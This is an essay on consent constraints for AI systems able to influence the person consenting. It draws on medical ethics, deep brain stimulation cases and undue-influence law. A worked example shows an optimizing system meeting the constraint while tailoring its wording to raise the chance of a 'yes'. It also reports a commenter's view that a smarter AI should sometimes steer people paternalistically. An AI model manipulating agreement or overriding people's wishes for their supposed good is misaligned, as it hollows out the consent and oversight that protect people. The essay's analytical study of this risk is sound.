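# Consent as a limit on AI systems that can influence the person consenting

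## What consent does, and why influence over the consenter weakens it

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives voluntarily, with the capacity to make the decision and an understanding of the facts that matter to it. It is the central rule of modern medical and research ethics. Over the twentieth century it replaced the view that patients should trust the doctor to know best, and the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent a condition of all research on people. The same rule can serve as a safeguard for AI by allowing a system to take an action that affects a person only if that person has validly agreed to it. Such a rule is a consent constraint, and the person whose agreement the system needs is the consenter.

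An AI system that converses with people, selects what they read or keeps a record of what has influenced them before can change what they believe and want. Requiring their consent should limit what the system does, but the system can use this influence to get them to agree.

### How a "yes" makes an act permissible

Consent is one party's agreement to another doing a particular thing to them, under a particular description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a man who agrees to a physician touching his testicles in an examination for cancer. Without his agreement, the same touch would be a serious wrong. His agreement lifts the physician's duty not to touch him, but only for this examination. Philosophers call this the "moral magic" of consent, and Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, a paper on AI agents, illustrates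 it with the difference between borrowing and stealing. Healey, in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, calls the usual account of this power the Gate Opener Model, because on that account consent gives a person control over whether others may act in certain ways. Healey thinks the model is inadequate, but it describes well what a designer wants from a consent constraint, which is a gate that only the person can open.

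Agreement counts as valid consent only if it meets certain conditions. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) sets out and refines the usual list. Disclosure requires someone to tell the person the material facts, meaning the risks and benefits that a reasonable patient would need to choose among the alternatives. Understanding requires the person to grasp those facts. Voluntariness requires the decision to be the person's own. Threats destroy voluntariness, and so can undue influence, which is pressure or exploited trust that takes away someone's control over a decision without any threat or lie. Capacity is the ability to make the particular decision at the time it is needed. Authorization is the act of permitting somebody to go ahead.

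Doctors have often overlooked that last element. In a 1982 survey of American physicians, only 26 percent mentioned the patient's permission or agreement to treatment when asked what informed consent meant to them. On a related question, only 9 percent mentioned the patient making a choice. Most seem to have thought of informed consent as informing the patient.

Beauchamp and Faden distinguish two meanings of informed consent. In the first, it is an autonomous authorization, which means the person intentionally permits the act, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. In the second, it is whatever approval satisfies an institution's rules. A thoughtful sixteen-year-old may autonomously authorize an operation without having the legal power to consent to it, while an adult who signs a form without reading it satisfies the hospital but authorizes very little.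 A ticked box or a recorded "yes" establishes consent only in the institutional sense. For consent in the first sense, Beauchamp and Faden also require that "influences that engineer the outcome" do not control the agreement. A record of the answer alone cannot show whether this condition was met, because the condition concerns how the person came to agree.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

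Bioethics has mostly classified influences on a decision using the scheme in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, with Nancy King, 1986). As Blumenthal-Barby (2012) summarizes it in *Between Reason and Coercion*, persuasion is influence by reason and argument, and coercion is influence by irresistible threats of harm. Manipulation alters the choices open to a person, or the person's perception of them, by means that are neither rational argument nor coercion. Examples include lying, withholding or slanting information, flattery, and playing on fear. The standard view in the field is that persuasion is always acceptable and coercion almost never. Faden and Beauchamp did not condemn all manipulation. They held that whether it undermines a decision depends on how hard the person finds it to resist and how far it interferes with understanding.

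Blumenthal-Barby objects that the middle category of this scheme is too wide, since it includes a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture and a husband who cheers up his wife with a compliment. Another objection is that the test of resistibility misses the influences that worry people most. If someone hides an option from a patient, or steers her with cues she never notices, the problem is that she doesn't know there is anything to resist.

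Bloche (1996), in *Beyond Autonomy*, points out that Faden and Beauchamp's 1986 account treats pressure as reducing a chooser's autonomy only if someone applies it on purpose. Coercion, for example, requires someone who intends to influence another person by a severe threat that is credible and irresistible. In medicine, this requirement allows a patient to consent freely even though illness and poverty press on her. It matters more for software because it excludes influence that nobody intended. A system may settle on a wording because it raised the system's score in training, without any engineer having wanted or noticed it. On a strict reading, nobody has manipulated the patient, yet her position is the same as if a salesman had chosen the words on purpose.

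### Why a constraint does not stop a system from producing consent

A consent constraint rules out actions the person has not consented to, however good their results, and lets the system rank the remaining actions by whatever goal it already has. It is easy to confuse with an instruction to give people what they want, which ranks all the available actions by how much the person would like the results.

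People can consent to something they do not prefer, as when a patient lets a trainee draw her blood although she would rather have the senior nurse. They can also refuse something that would please them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the Jehovah's Witness who turns down a life-saving transfusion, and also imagines patients who refuse treatment that a highly reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had. A consent constraint would prevent an AI system from treating those patients, even though a system that only satisfied preferences would treat them.

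That is the attraction of the constraint, and a small invented example exposes its weakness. Suppose a system gains 10 units if an operation goes ahead and nothing if it does not. It may not operate without the patient's agreement. It can ask in neutral wording, in which case the patient agrees with probability 0.4, or in wording tailored to this patient, every sentence of it true, in which case the patient agrees with probability 0.8. The expected gains are

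- neutral wording: 0.4 × 10 = 4
- tailored wording: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Both courses obey the constraint, because the system doesn't operate on anyone who has refused in either one. A system that maximizes its expected gain therefore picks the tailored wording, and would give up as much as 4 units to find it. The constraint limits what the system does after the person answers, but not how it influences the answer.

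In the same example, influence over the patient weakens the constraint. Without the constraint, the system would operate every time and gain 10. If it has to ask, and the patient agrees with probability *p*, its expected gain falls by 10 × (1 − *p*). That is a loss of 6 units with the neutral wording and 2 with the tailored one. As *p* approaches 1, the loss approaches zero, and the system behaves almost exactly as it would if it didn't have to ask.

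The measured effects of AI persuasion are mostly smaller than the jump from 0.4 to 0.8 in the example. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) collect experiments on it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In one, with 76,977 participants, conversation with a model shifted agreement on policy issues by 12 percentage points. In another, models shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 points, and human persuaders shifted them by 9. Changing a survey answer has far smaller consequences for a person than agreeing to an operation, and Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence about effects outside the laboratory. But the argument does not need a large effect. In the example, a shift of 12 points is worth 1.2 units, and a system that maximizes will produce that shift if it has no better option.

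Human doctors face the same temptation. Blumenthal-Barby considers a physician who tries to win a patient's consent to an operation by giving its survival rate and leaving out its mortality rate. If 90 patients in 100 survive, then 10 die, so the two descriptions carry the same information and neither is false. To judge such cases, Blumenthal-Barby asks whether the influence blocks or burdens the person's options, whether the person is aware of it and understands how it works, and what attitude the person would take to it if they found out. The framing blocks no option and the patient does not notice it, so the judgment depends largely on what her attitude would be.

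Blumenthal-Barby observes that a patient's reaction to her doctor's influence can depend on how it is described. She may well object if she hears that the doctor chose the wording to make her more likely to agree, but she may not mind if she hears that the doctor wanted to spare her needless fright and thought the operation suited her values. Both descriptions can fit the same conversation, so whoever asks her about the influence can affect her answer by how they word the question.

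### The regress, and people who ask for influence

Requiring the system to get consent to tailor its wording, as well as to operate, would not remove its incentive to influence the patient, because it must also word the request for that consent. Suppose the patient permits tailoring with probability *q*, and the system uses the neutral wording if the patient refuses. Its expected gain is then 0.8 × 10 × *q* + 0.4 × 10 × (1 − *q*) = 4 + 4*q*. The gain rises with *q*, so the system has a reason to tailor the request for permission to tailor. Requiring consent for that tailoring would take a third request, and so on without end. No request in the series is free of influence, because every request has wording, timing and an order of presentation.

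One way out is to exempt certain influences from the rule. Bioethics already does this by allowing doctors to give reasons and arguments without first asking permission. A hospital could also set the wording of the opening request without the system's input. Either measure ends the series, but somebody must then decide which influences deserve exemption or which wording is fair.

Another solution is for the person to ask for the influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people can meaningfully consent to influence, as when someone asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. This is a good reply to the claim that consent to influence is impossible. Because the learner starts the exchange, the system has no initial request for consent that it could tailor to her. She also names the result she wants and can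 later compare it with what she got. People often do this when they hire a coach or ask a friend to nag them.

The reply covers influence toward a goal the person has chosen, but the operation in the example is the system's goal. The reply is also weaker where the system has been influencing the person for some time, since the wish to learn mathematics, or to continue for another year, may by then be partly the system's doing. Medical ethics faces a similar problem with patients who want to hand all their decisions to the doctor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually frown on such blanket consent, while an arrangement that the patient can end at any moment is easier to accept. By that standard, the learner's request is valid for as long as she can effectively withdraw it.

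### Kumar's statement of the problem

In *Consent across power differentials*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Ramana Kumar (2024) asks how anyone can respect the wishes of a subject over whom they have a great deal of control. The difficulty is that the powerful party can manipulate any indicator of whether it is respecting those wishes, and can do so without meaning to. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, say and do in different settings, where a setting may be no more than the babysitter's own manner. The example raises the question of whether such a babysitter can offer the child a meaningful choice.

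Many familiar abuses of consent involve a powerful party with an agenda of its own; Kumar mentions advertising and colonization. Good intentions would prevent those abuses, but they do not solve the babysitter's problem, which comes from prediction. If the babysitter knows that the child will ask for the park in one setting and for a story in another, then choosing the setting also chooses the request. Declining to arrange the setting does not help, because the child will be in some setting regardless, and the babysitter knows what the child will ask for there too. Kumar lists intelligence, speed and knowledge as forms of power, alongside brute force and the support of others, and capable AI systems could have a great deal of the first three.

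One commenter on the post notes that powerful people find it hard to avoid surrounding themselves with sycophants, even when they sincerely want to, because the wish only gives sycophants the added requirement of not seeming sycophantic. A consent constraint can similarly become one more requirement for an optimizing system to meet.

Kumar also rejects the simple picture of consent as exchanging information, agreeing terms and then acting. He thinks much of what respect involves comes afterwards. Beyond a single "yes", the subject needs recourse, room for a change of mind, and room to realize things that nobody could have made plain at the start. This applies to the operation too, but a patient cannot take back a completed operation, so nearly all the protection for irreversible acts must come before the act. Kumar tentatively suggests reducing the difference in power as far as possible and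 making decisions jointly. He concedes that wishes may not be solid enough to be the object of respect, and that he has no complete answer.

One commenter disputes the premise, arguing that consent assumes people are the best judges of their own welfare. That is nearly always true among adult humans, the commenter says, but might be false compared with a much more intelligent machine acting for their good. Such a machine should sometimes steer people away from dangers they cannot grasp, as a babysitter distracts a baby. A separate comment quotes a related view, that concern for another's welfare, as distinct from their agency, makes sense mainly toward those much less capable than oneself, such as infants and animals. Kumar is very wary of that view because of paternalism. The argument from superior judgement is strong against the claim that consent is justified because it protects people's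 welfare. It is weaker against other justifications that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, such as the idea that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control. For example, a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a transfusion even if the doctors know better what would keep him alive.

### What counts as manipulation

If manipulation needs permission but reasons and arguments do not, a consent constraint depends on telling them apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, but they agree far less about how to determine which influences are manipulative. Even true statements can manipulate. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and accurately tells you about recent crashes. An AI system can also mislead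 by disclosing only one of its goals. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) describe a fitness assistant that says it optimizes for its user's health while it also optimizes for the time the user spends with it.

Carroll and colleagues characterize manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They find difficulties in every one.

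A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. More exactly, there must be a causal path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person. In the invented example, that path runs from the wording to the patient's answer to the 10 units of reward. Having an incentive to influence someone is different from manipulating them, since a poorly trained system may never act on the incentive, and a system without one could still manipulate someone by chance.

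Intent distinguishes systematic influence from accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning or reasoning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't require attributing a mind to it. A possible test is to change how the influence works and see whether the system adjusts. If patients began to respond better to the neutral wording and the system switched to it, that would suggest it had been choosing words for their effect. However, researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, and several proposed definitions require access to the system's model of the world, which is hard to read in a language model. But without intent, the definition of manipulation would include a harmful remark that a system made once while exploring at random.

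Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. On their account, someone who knows of the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. But awareness comes in degrees. People may not know how a system was trained, how it decides, or even that it is there, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance matters. Asking people whether they are aware of the influence is unreliable because the question itself can prompt a "yes", and the designers may not understand what their system is doing either.

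Deciding whether a system has harmed someone requires a baseline for comparison. What the person would have come to believe and want had the system done nothing is a more promising baseline than how they were before they met it, since people change anyway and often for the better, as when they read the news. Carroll and colleagues call the changes that happen under this inaction baseline "natural shifts" and point to two weaknesses. First, someone has to define "nothing", which for a social media feed might mean posts in order of date, a random selection, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Second, a person left alone may still change for the worse, for instance by becoming more politically polarized. The baseline is even harder to apply to the operation, because a system that must ask for consent cannot stay silent. Neutral wording has to stand in for inaction, and the surgeon's choice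 between survival and mortality rates shows that more than one wording may count as neutral.

Three years later, researchers still dispute the boundary between manipulation and rational persuasion. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as honest argument that leads a person to endorse a belief authentically. They call the distinction contentious in practice because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. Some of the evidence is hard to classify. In one experiment with 2,190 participants, three exchanges with an AI system lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, an effect that was still present two months later and that many would call beneficial. Attempts to train models not to manipulate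 raise the same dispute, because a developer who wants a model to promote users' autonomy must choose between what people want in the moment and what they say they want after reflection.

Carroll and colleagues report that some researchers have proposed the strictest response, which is to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. They object that this would condemn a system that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more, even though such a system is useful only if it changes what pupils believe. Bengio and colleagues similarly think that regulations to limit the harm from manipulation will probably curtail educational, emotional and commercial uses that people value.

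## A Parkinson's patient whose treatment changed his judgement

The inaction baseline is hard to apply because usually nobody can observe what a person would have wanted without some influence. Deep brain stimulation is a partial exception. A surgeon implants electrodes in the brain, and a stimulator under the skin of the chest sends a current through them. The treatment relieves the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, but in some patients it also changes mood and judgement. Most of these changes fade within hours of switching off the current, so a doctor can ask a patient the same question with and without the influence.

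### A choice between a nursing home and a psychiatric ward

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a much-discussed case of a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he began deep brain stimulation, he was admitted to hospital in a manic state. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and had run up serious debts, and he lacked the capacity to decide about his treatment. The stimulation had caused the mania, and a mood stabilizer did not help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood, insight and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed.

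No stimulator setting left him both mentally well and able to move about. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that the margin between disability and mania had narrowed as his disease progressed. In the end he could live either in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself reasonably well.

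The doctors relied on the answer he gave without stimulation, when they considered him competent. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, and was then legally committed to a regional psychiatric hospital, as he wished. He had agreed, while competent, to be confined in a state in which he would no longer be competent.

*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) quotes the ethicist Glannon, who called this a paradox because an autonomous decision took away the man's capacity to make later ones, including a decision to stop. His doctors could switch off the current to restore that capacity and then ask him again, but he would depend on them to do it.

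Choices this stark are rare. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, cite an estimate that about 4 percent of patients stimulated at the same brain site develop hypomania, a milder form of mania.

### What a capacity assessment measures

Doctors generally assess capacity by looking at four abilities, which Mandarelli, Moretti and colleagues (2018), in *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation*, explain for patients considering this treatment:

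- understanding, which means grasping and retaining the facts about the illness, the treatment and the alternatives
- appreciating, which means recognizing that those facts apply to oneself
- reasoning, which means comparing the options and their likely effects on daily life in a logical way
- expressing a choice, which means stating a clear decision of one's own.

Mandarelli and colleagues report that researchers have linked incapacity to particular symptoms, including mania, more than to particular diagnoses. Mania could damage some of the four abilities and spare others. With the stimulation on, the Dutch patient could presumably still say what he wanted, and perhaps repeat what his doctors had told him. Appreciation was probably harder for him. A man with grandiose ideas may accept that stimulation makes some patients manic but deny that it has made him manic. His reasoning would also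 suffer if he was sure that his debts would go away on their own.

With the stimulation off he was bedridden, but none of the four abilities requires walking. He could understand what each place offered, recognize that either could be his own future, compare them and say which he preferred.

The assessment worked in his case because the current took away his capacity. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, point out that stimulation can also change what a patient chooses while leaving capacity intact. They imagine Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and learns that she has bowel cancer. She could have an operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or a harder one that would try to remove it. When the device is on, her mood is low and she finds the risks and long recovery of the harder operation unacceptable.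 When it is off, she is more confident and leans towards the harder operation. She passes the English legal test of capacity in both states because she can understand, retain and weigh the information and communicate a decision.

The four abilities concern how a person uses information. An assessor can check that Ruth knows the risks and that her refusal follows from how much she fears them, but the assessment does not cover why she fears them so much. There is a good reason for this omission, because if doctors could set aside a choice based on where the patient's values came from, they could overrule anyone whose values struck them as odd. But it also leaves patients exposed to any influence that changes how heavily they weigh a risk without impairing their comprehension. An AI system's tailored wording could change many decisions in this way without reducing any patient's capacity.

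### Knowing what the changed state is like

Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, argues that people can more easily give valid consent to a treatment if its effects are reversible. Pugh calls the effects of deep brain stimulation reversible in a "full-blooded" sense because people can control when they start and stop. Being temporary is not enough, since a person with a cold cannot decide when it ends. The alternative to stimulation is often a lesion, in which a surgeon permanently destroys a small area of the brain. A patient with a stimulator can accept the risk of a side effect and still act on her wish to be rid of it if it occurs.

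Reversibility also helps with a problem raised by the philosopher L. A. Paul. A transformative experience is radically new to a person and changes her fundamentally. She cannot know beforehand what it will be like, so it is unclear how she could understand it well enough to consent to it. The experience may also change the values by which she would judge it. Pugh thinks treatment-induced mania is plausibly transformative. By the time the Dutch patient had to choose, however, he knew what it was like to be manic but able to move, and to be severely disabled but not manic. He could try both conditions because his treatment, unlike a lesion, was reversible.

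This is a convincing answer to the problem of ignorance, but a weaker one to the problem of changing values. Someone who has tried both conditions must still compare them by the values he holds in one of them. With the stimulator off, the Dutch patient judged his mania while free of it, but he was also unable to get out of bed, and the full severity of his illness put pressure on his decision.

Patients also have less control than Pugh's argument suggests. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert observe that a patient can stop taking a pill without asking anybody, but depends largely on the doctor for a stimulator's settings. Some effects may also continue after stimulation stops. Pugh cites research on patients with movement disorders whose clinical benefits persisted after more than four and a half years of stimulation, possibly because the brain had reorganized itself. Pugh replies that such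 patients have years to get used to the treatment or to stop it. But for most of those years, they are under stimulation while deciding whether to stop.

### A patient who approves only while stimulated

Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, imagine a woman with anorexia who validly consents to stimulation. While the current is on, she endorses the change in her desires, tells her doctors so and asks for more. Once the effects wear off, she is horrified by what happened and withdraws her consent.

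Asking a person whether she approves of a change is a natural way to check whether it is acceptable, but this check can fail when the change also affects her judgement. Harry Frankfurt's influential account of freedom supports the check. It holds that people act freely when they are moved by desires that they want to be moved by, so an addict who hates his craving is not free when he gives in to it. In the imagined patient, however, stimulation changes both her desire to eat and her opinion of that desire. Her approval is therefore an effect of the treatment and cannot serve as independent evidence in its favour. Her behaviour would not settle the matter either, because, as Maslen and colleagues note, someone who keeps stimulating a part of the brain involved in reward may be strongly motivated to continue without valuing the result.

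Maslen and colleagues reject treating her approval as recovery and her horror as a symptom, because that presumes a patient must really want to get better. They also decline to call either state her true self. They advise considering how her preferences develop over time, both on and off stimulation, and how stable they are. That would expose a passing enthusiasm, but it would not help if she welcomed the change whenever stimulation was on and was horrified by it whenever stimulation was off, since both opinions would then be stable.

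### Whether the wish was his own

Philosophers also disagree about whether the Dutch patient's choice was authentic, meaning that it expressed who he really was. In a 2013 article that Richter quotes, Kraemer suggested that the patient may have chosen stimulation because "he felt authentic in the stimulated state" and found his life without it alienating. If so, he was choosing which person to be as well as how well he could move.

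Richter objects that this is speculative, because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation of the case and not on anything the patient said about himself. The objection is sound, because the known facts fit a simpler explanation equally well: the patient would rather be manic and mobile than clear-headed and confined to bed.

Other patients have given differing accounts of how stimulation affected their sense of themselves. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* discusses a study by De Haan and colleagues of people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt they had become more themselves, while others felt the treatment had made them behave in ways alien to them. Gilbert and colleagues found a similar division among Parkinson's patients, according to *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*. Some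 experienced the change as a decline and felt powerless, while others felt it had restored parts of who they were before the disease.

The Dutch patient's testimony would therefore have been useful, but it might not have resolved the dispute. Meier and D'Sa point out that people often cannot separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because the two merge into one seemingly coherent story.

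Beeker and colleagues, writing about depressed patients, object to any use of authenticity as a test of capacity. Doctors could apply the test only after the patient had decided, and they would probably find a choice inauthentic when they disagreed with it, which invites paternalism. Severe illness can also change what people care about quickly and legitimately, so a break with earlier wishes is weak evidence that a choice is inauthentic.

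Yet Beeker and colleagues do not accept every choice a patient understands. They discuss a 49-year-old woman whose doctors offered her electroconvulsive therapy for depression and told her that about 1 patient in 3,000 dies of complications. She agreed, and said she hoped to be the one. Beeker and colleagues consider her unable to consent, because informed consent exists to protect people's interest in their own wellbeing and she was using it to get harmed. Her answer suggests she understood the risk. If her motive invalidates her consent, doctors must sometimes look beyond the four abilities, though the danger of paternalism is a reason to do so rarely.

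### When the two answers conflict

Meier and D'Sa propose a procedure that avoids the question of which self is authentic. A doctor should offer to ask the patient with the device on and again with it off. If the answers agree, nobody needs to look further. If they differ, as Ruth's do, Meier and D'Sa see five ways to proceed, without calling any of them best.

The doctor could follow the answer Ruth gives in her usual state, because she will probably live with the result in that state. This fails if her disease later requires a different setting. The doctor could instead follow her latest answer, as the law now does for patients with capacity, or her earliest answer, which would need a new legal mechanism. Either rule can make the outcome depend on whether the device happened to be on that day. The doctor could also change the treatments on offer until Ruth picks the same one in both states,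 but this may leave her with hardly any choice.

The most thorough method is to record Ruth's reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. This takes a lot of time, and it cannot give her a neutral position, because she has to read the reasons with the current either on or off. If she still disagrees with herself, she has no third state in which to decide between the two judgements.

Ruth may also refuse the comparison. Because she has capacity, her doctors can recommend that she switch the device off for a consultation, but they cannot insist on it or hold a refusal against her.

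### Deciding in advance

Some people with bipolar disorder want to settle a similar conflict in advance. In a self-binding directive, a person who is well instructs clinicians to treat her during a future severe episode even if she refuses at the time. These directives suit bipolar disorder because severe episodes tend to recur and people usually regain capacity between them. She therefore knows from experience what she is authorizing and how she is likely to react.

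Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a 2017 survey of 932 people diagnosed with bipolar disorder, most of them from the UK. Of these, 719 (77 percent) thought self-binding was a good idea, 120 (13 percent) were undecided and 90 (10 percent) were against it. In all, 565 people gave reasons that the researchers could analyse, and 463 of them were in favour. Of those 463, 411 (89 percent) said that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

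Many respondents knew what they were endorsing, since 193 of the 565 who gave usable reasons had been detained under mental health law at least once. Of those 193, 165 (85 percent) supported self-binding. The exact level of support is less certain. The charity Bipolar UK sent the survey to 20,134 people, and the response rate, counting carers, was 5.61 percent. Respondents also read at the start of the question that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged them to agree.

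Better drafting could not answer all of the opponents' objections. Of the 65 who explained their opposition, 33 had practical worries about writing and applying the directives, but 26 said that their thinking during illness was valid, and 26 objected on principle, for example because the directives would violate their rights. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities similarly rejects the notion of impaired decision-making capacity and calls for an end to all involuntary treatment.

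Another difficulty is that a directive prevents the most harm if clinicians act early in an episode, when the person may still have capacity. Clinicians would then be overruling a competent refusal because of an older agreement, which is Meier and D'Sa's rule of the earliest answer. Supporters can reply that the person foresaw this refusal and asked clinicians to ignore it. That reply is strong if the person has had several episodes, but much weaker after only one.

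Some countries already give the directives legal force. The Netherlands has had legal provisions for them since 2008, which it updated in 2020. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with Dutch service users and professionals who had experience with the directives. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews in Germany with 17 service users, relatives and professionals, and a discussion with five researchers. Such studies can reveal benefits and risks that a questionnaire would miss, but they cannot measure how many people would want a directive.

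### When no unaffected state exists

The Dutch patient and a person who writes a self-binding directive can both decide while the influence in question is absent, and both have already felt its effects. Their agreement is credible because both conditions hold, which is uncommon even in medicine. Some psychiatric drugs take weeks to leave the body. The effects of electroconvulsive therapy last too long for a doctor to compare answers with and without it, and those of a lesion are usually permanent. In one of the larger trials of brain stimulation for depression, according to Beeker and colleagues, the participants' current episode had lasted 10.8 years on average, so a doctor looking for a decision made while such a patient was well would have to go back about a decade.

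Other people can only partly fill the gap. Meier and D'Sa doubt that clinicians usually know a patient's life well enough to notice subtle changes in her values. A relative might, but the relative would also influence the decision, and a patient with capacity would first have to agree to involve them.

Switching off a stimulator does not fully restore the earlier person, because the patient remembers what happened while it was on. The problem is much larger with an AI system that influences people through conversation. Turning off a chatbot prevents further influence, but its user keeps the beliefs and wishes she formed while talking to it. She was last free of its influence before she first used it, when she did not yet know what using it would be like.

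## Pressure from family and payments to research volunteers

A doctor can switch off a stimulator to learn what a patient would say without it, but nobody can remove a parent's influence that way. English judges have had to decide whether a patient's answer was her own when the influence came from a lifelong relationship and nobody else had heard the conversation. The best-known case is the Court of Appeal's *Re T (Adult: Refusal of Medical Treatment)* (1992).

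### A refusal after time alone with her mother

Miss T was 20 years old and 34 weeks pregnant when she had a road accident in July 1992. Three days later she went into hospital with severe chest pain and pneumonia, and the staff gave her pethidine, a narcotic painkiller. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness who believed blood transfusion was a sin. Her father rejected the faith, and a custody order had forbidden the mother to bring her up in it. Miss T never joined, though she told the hospital she kept some of its beliefs.

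On the Sunday afternoon, after some time alone with her mother, Miss T told a nurse that she did not want a blood transfusion, although nobody had suggested one. That night she went into labour and travelled a few hundred yards by ambulance to the maternity unit, again alone with her mother. Shortly afterwards she repeated her refusal to a midwife and asked a doctor whether he could use other fluids. He said that he could, although they carried oxygen less well, and that a caesarean seldom required a transfusion. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had read to her or explained. Her baby was stillborn. By the Monday night she was in intensive care, where the consultant would have given her blood without hesitation if she had not refused it.

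Her father and her boyfriend went to court. The trial judge found that she had the capacity to refuse, and that her mother had influenced her without destroying her will. But he allowed the transfusion because the staff had reassured and misinformed her, so her refusal did not extend to a life-threatening emergency. The Court of Appeal upheld the result, and all three judges agreed that she had not validly refused. Two of them, Lord Donaldson and Lady Justice Butler-Sloss, also saw abundant evidence that her mother's influence had invalidated the refusal.

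### When persuasion overbears a patient's will

Lord Donaldson's test allows relatives to try hard to persuade a patient, as long as they do not "overbear the independence of the patient's decision". Doctors should ask whether the patient means what she says, or is saying it to avoid conflict, to satisfy someone else, or because she can no longer think for herself.

The patient's condition matters because someone who is exhausted, in pain or depressed is less able to resist. Butler-Sloss cited an 1886 dispute over a will, in which the judge observed that just talking to a very sick person may tire his brain so much that he agrees to anything. The relationship matters because a parent or spouse can have much more influence than other people, and religious arguments are more persuasive when they come from someone so close. Lord Donaldson wanted these facts to alert doctors only to the possibility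 of undue influence.

Butler-Sloss accepted that Miss T had capacity but still concluded that the decision was not genuinely hers. The law of undue influence can therefore protect a patient who passes a capacity assessment. But the test is vague. Lord Justice Staughton said that every decision results from some influence, and could define influence as undue only when it makes a patient depart from her own wishes to an extent that the law regards as undue. That definition is nearly circular, and it requires the court to know what the patient's own wishes were. The court had some evidence of Miss T's wishes, since she lived in ways the faith forbade and her father was sure that she would take blood rather than die.

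The judges had almost no direct evidence of the influence, because Miss T was never able to describe the conversations and her mother chose not to testify. The judges relied on the timing, since both refusals came unexpectedly, just after the two had been alone together.

The case also concerned a refusal, whereas a consent constraint depends on agreement. Staughton's account of undue influence covers both, but he observed that doubts about a consent trouble doctors less than doubts about a refusal. A surgeon may lawfully perform an urgent operation on an unconscious patient whether she gave valid consent earlier or made no valid decision. If Miss T's father had talked her into accepting blood, probably nobody would have gone to court.

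In a later case the pressure came from the medical team. A man had withdrawn his consent for a clinic to keep and use his sperm, and the court had to decide whether the withdrawal was valid. The judges applied *Re T*, held that pressure alone was not enough to set the withdrawal aside, and ruled that the sperm had to be destroyed.

In *Re T*, the hospital's barrister argued that a hospital need not inquire into a signed refusal once doctors have judged the patient competent, *The Independent* reported in 1992. Lord Donaldson rejected that argument and told doctors to consider whether the decision was really the patient's. One critic quoted in *The Independent* after the ruling complained that this gave doctors "an investigative rather than a caring role" and asked how far they were supposed to go.

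### Trust and suspicious transactions

Courts that hear financial cases have found a way to avoid some of this investigation. Staughton thought these cases did not apply to a patient who needs treatment, but they offer a more developed way of handling influence that leaves no evidence. The main authority is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his business, and later said that he had used undue influence to get her signature. Hill's *Undue Influence* (2025), which also covers the UK Supreme Court's return to the subject in June 2025, still lists *Etridge* among the most prominent cases.

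Someone who alleges undue influence must normally prove it. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other judges supported, explained that the burden of producing evidence shifts to the other party once she has proved two facts:

- she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that party had gained ascendancy over her
- the transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship do not readily account for it.

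If the other party then offers no satisfactory explanation, the court can infer undue influence without evidence of a particular threat or conversation. Lord Nicholls gives the example of an 1881 case in which an impoverished father got his inexperienced children to pledge their inheritance for his mortgage debts. The children won without direct proof of pressure, after the father did not come to court to explain himself.

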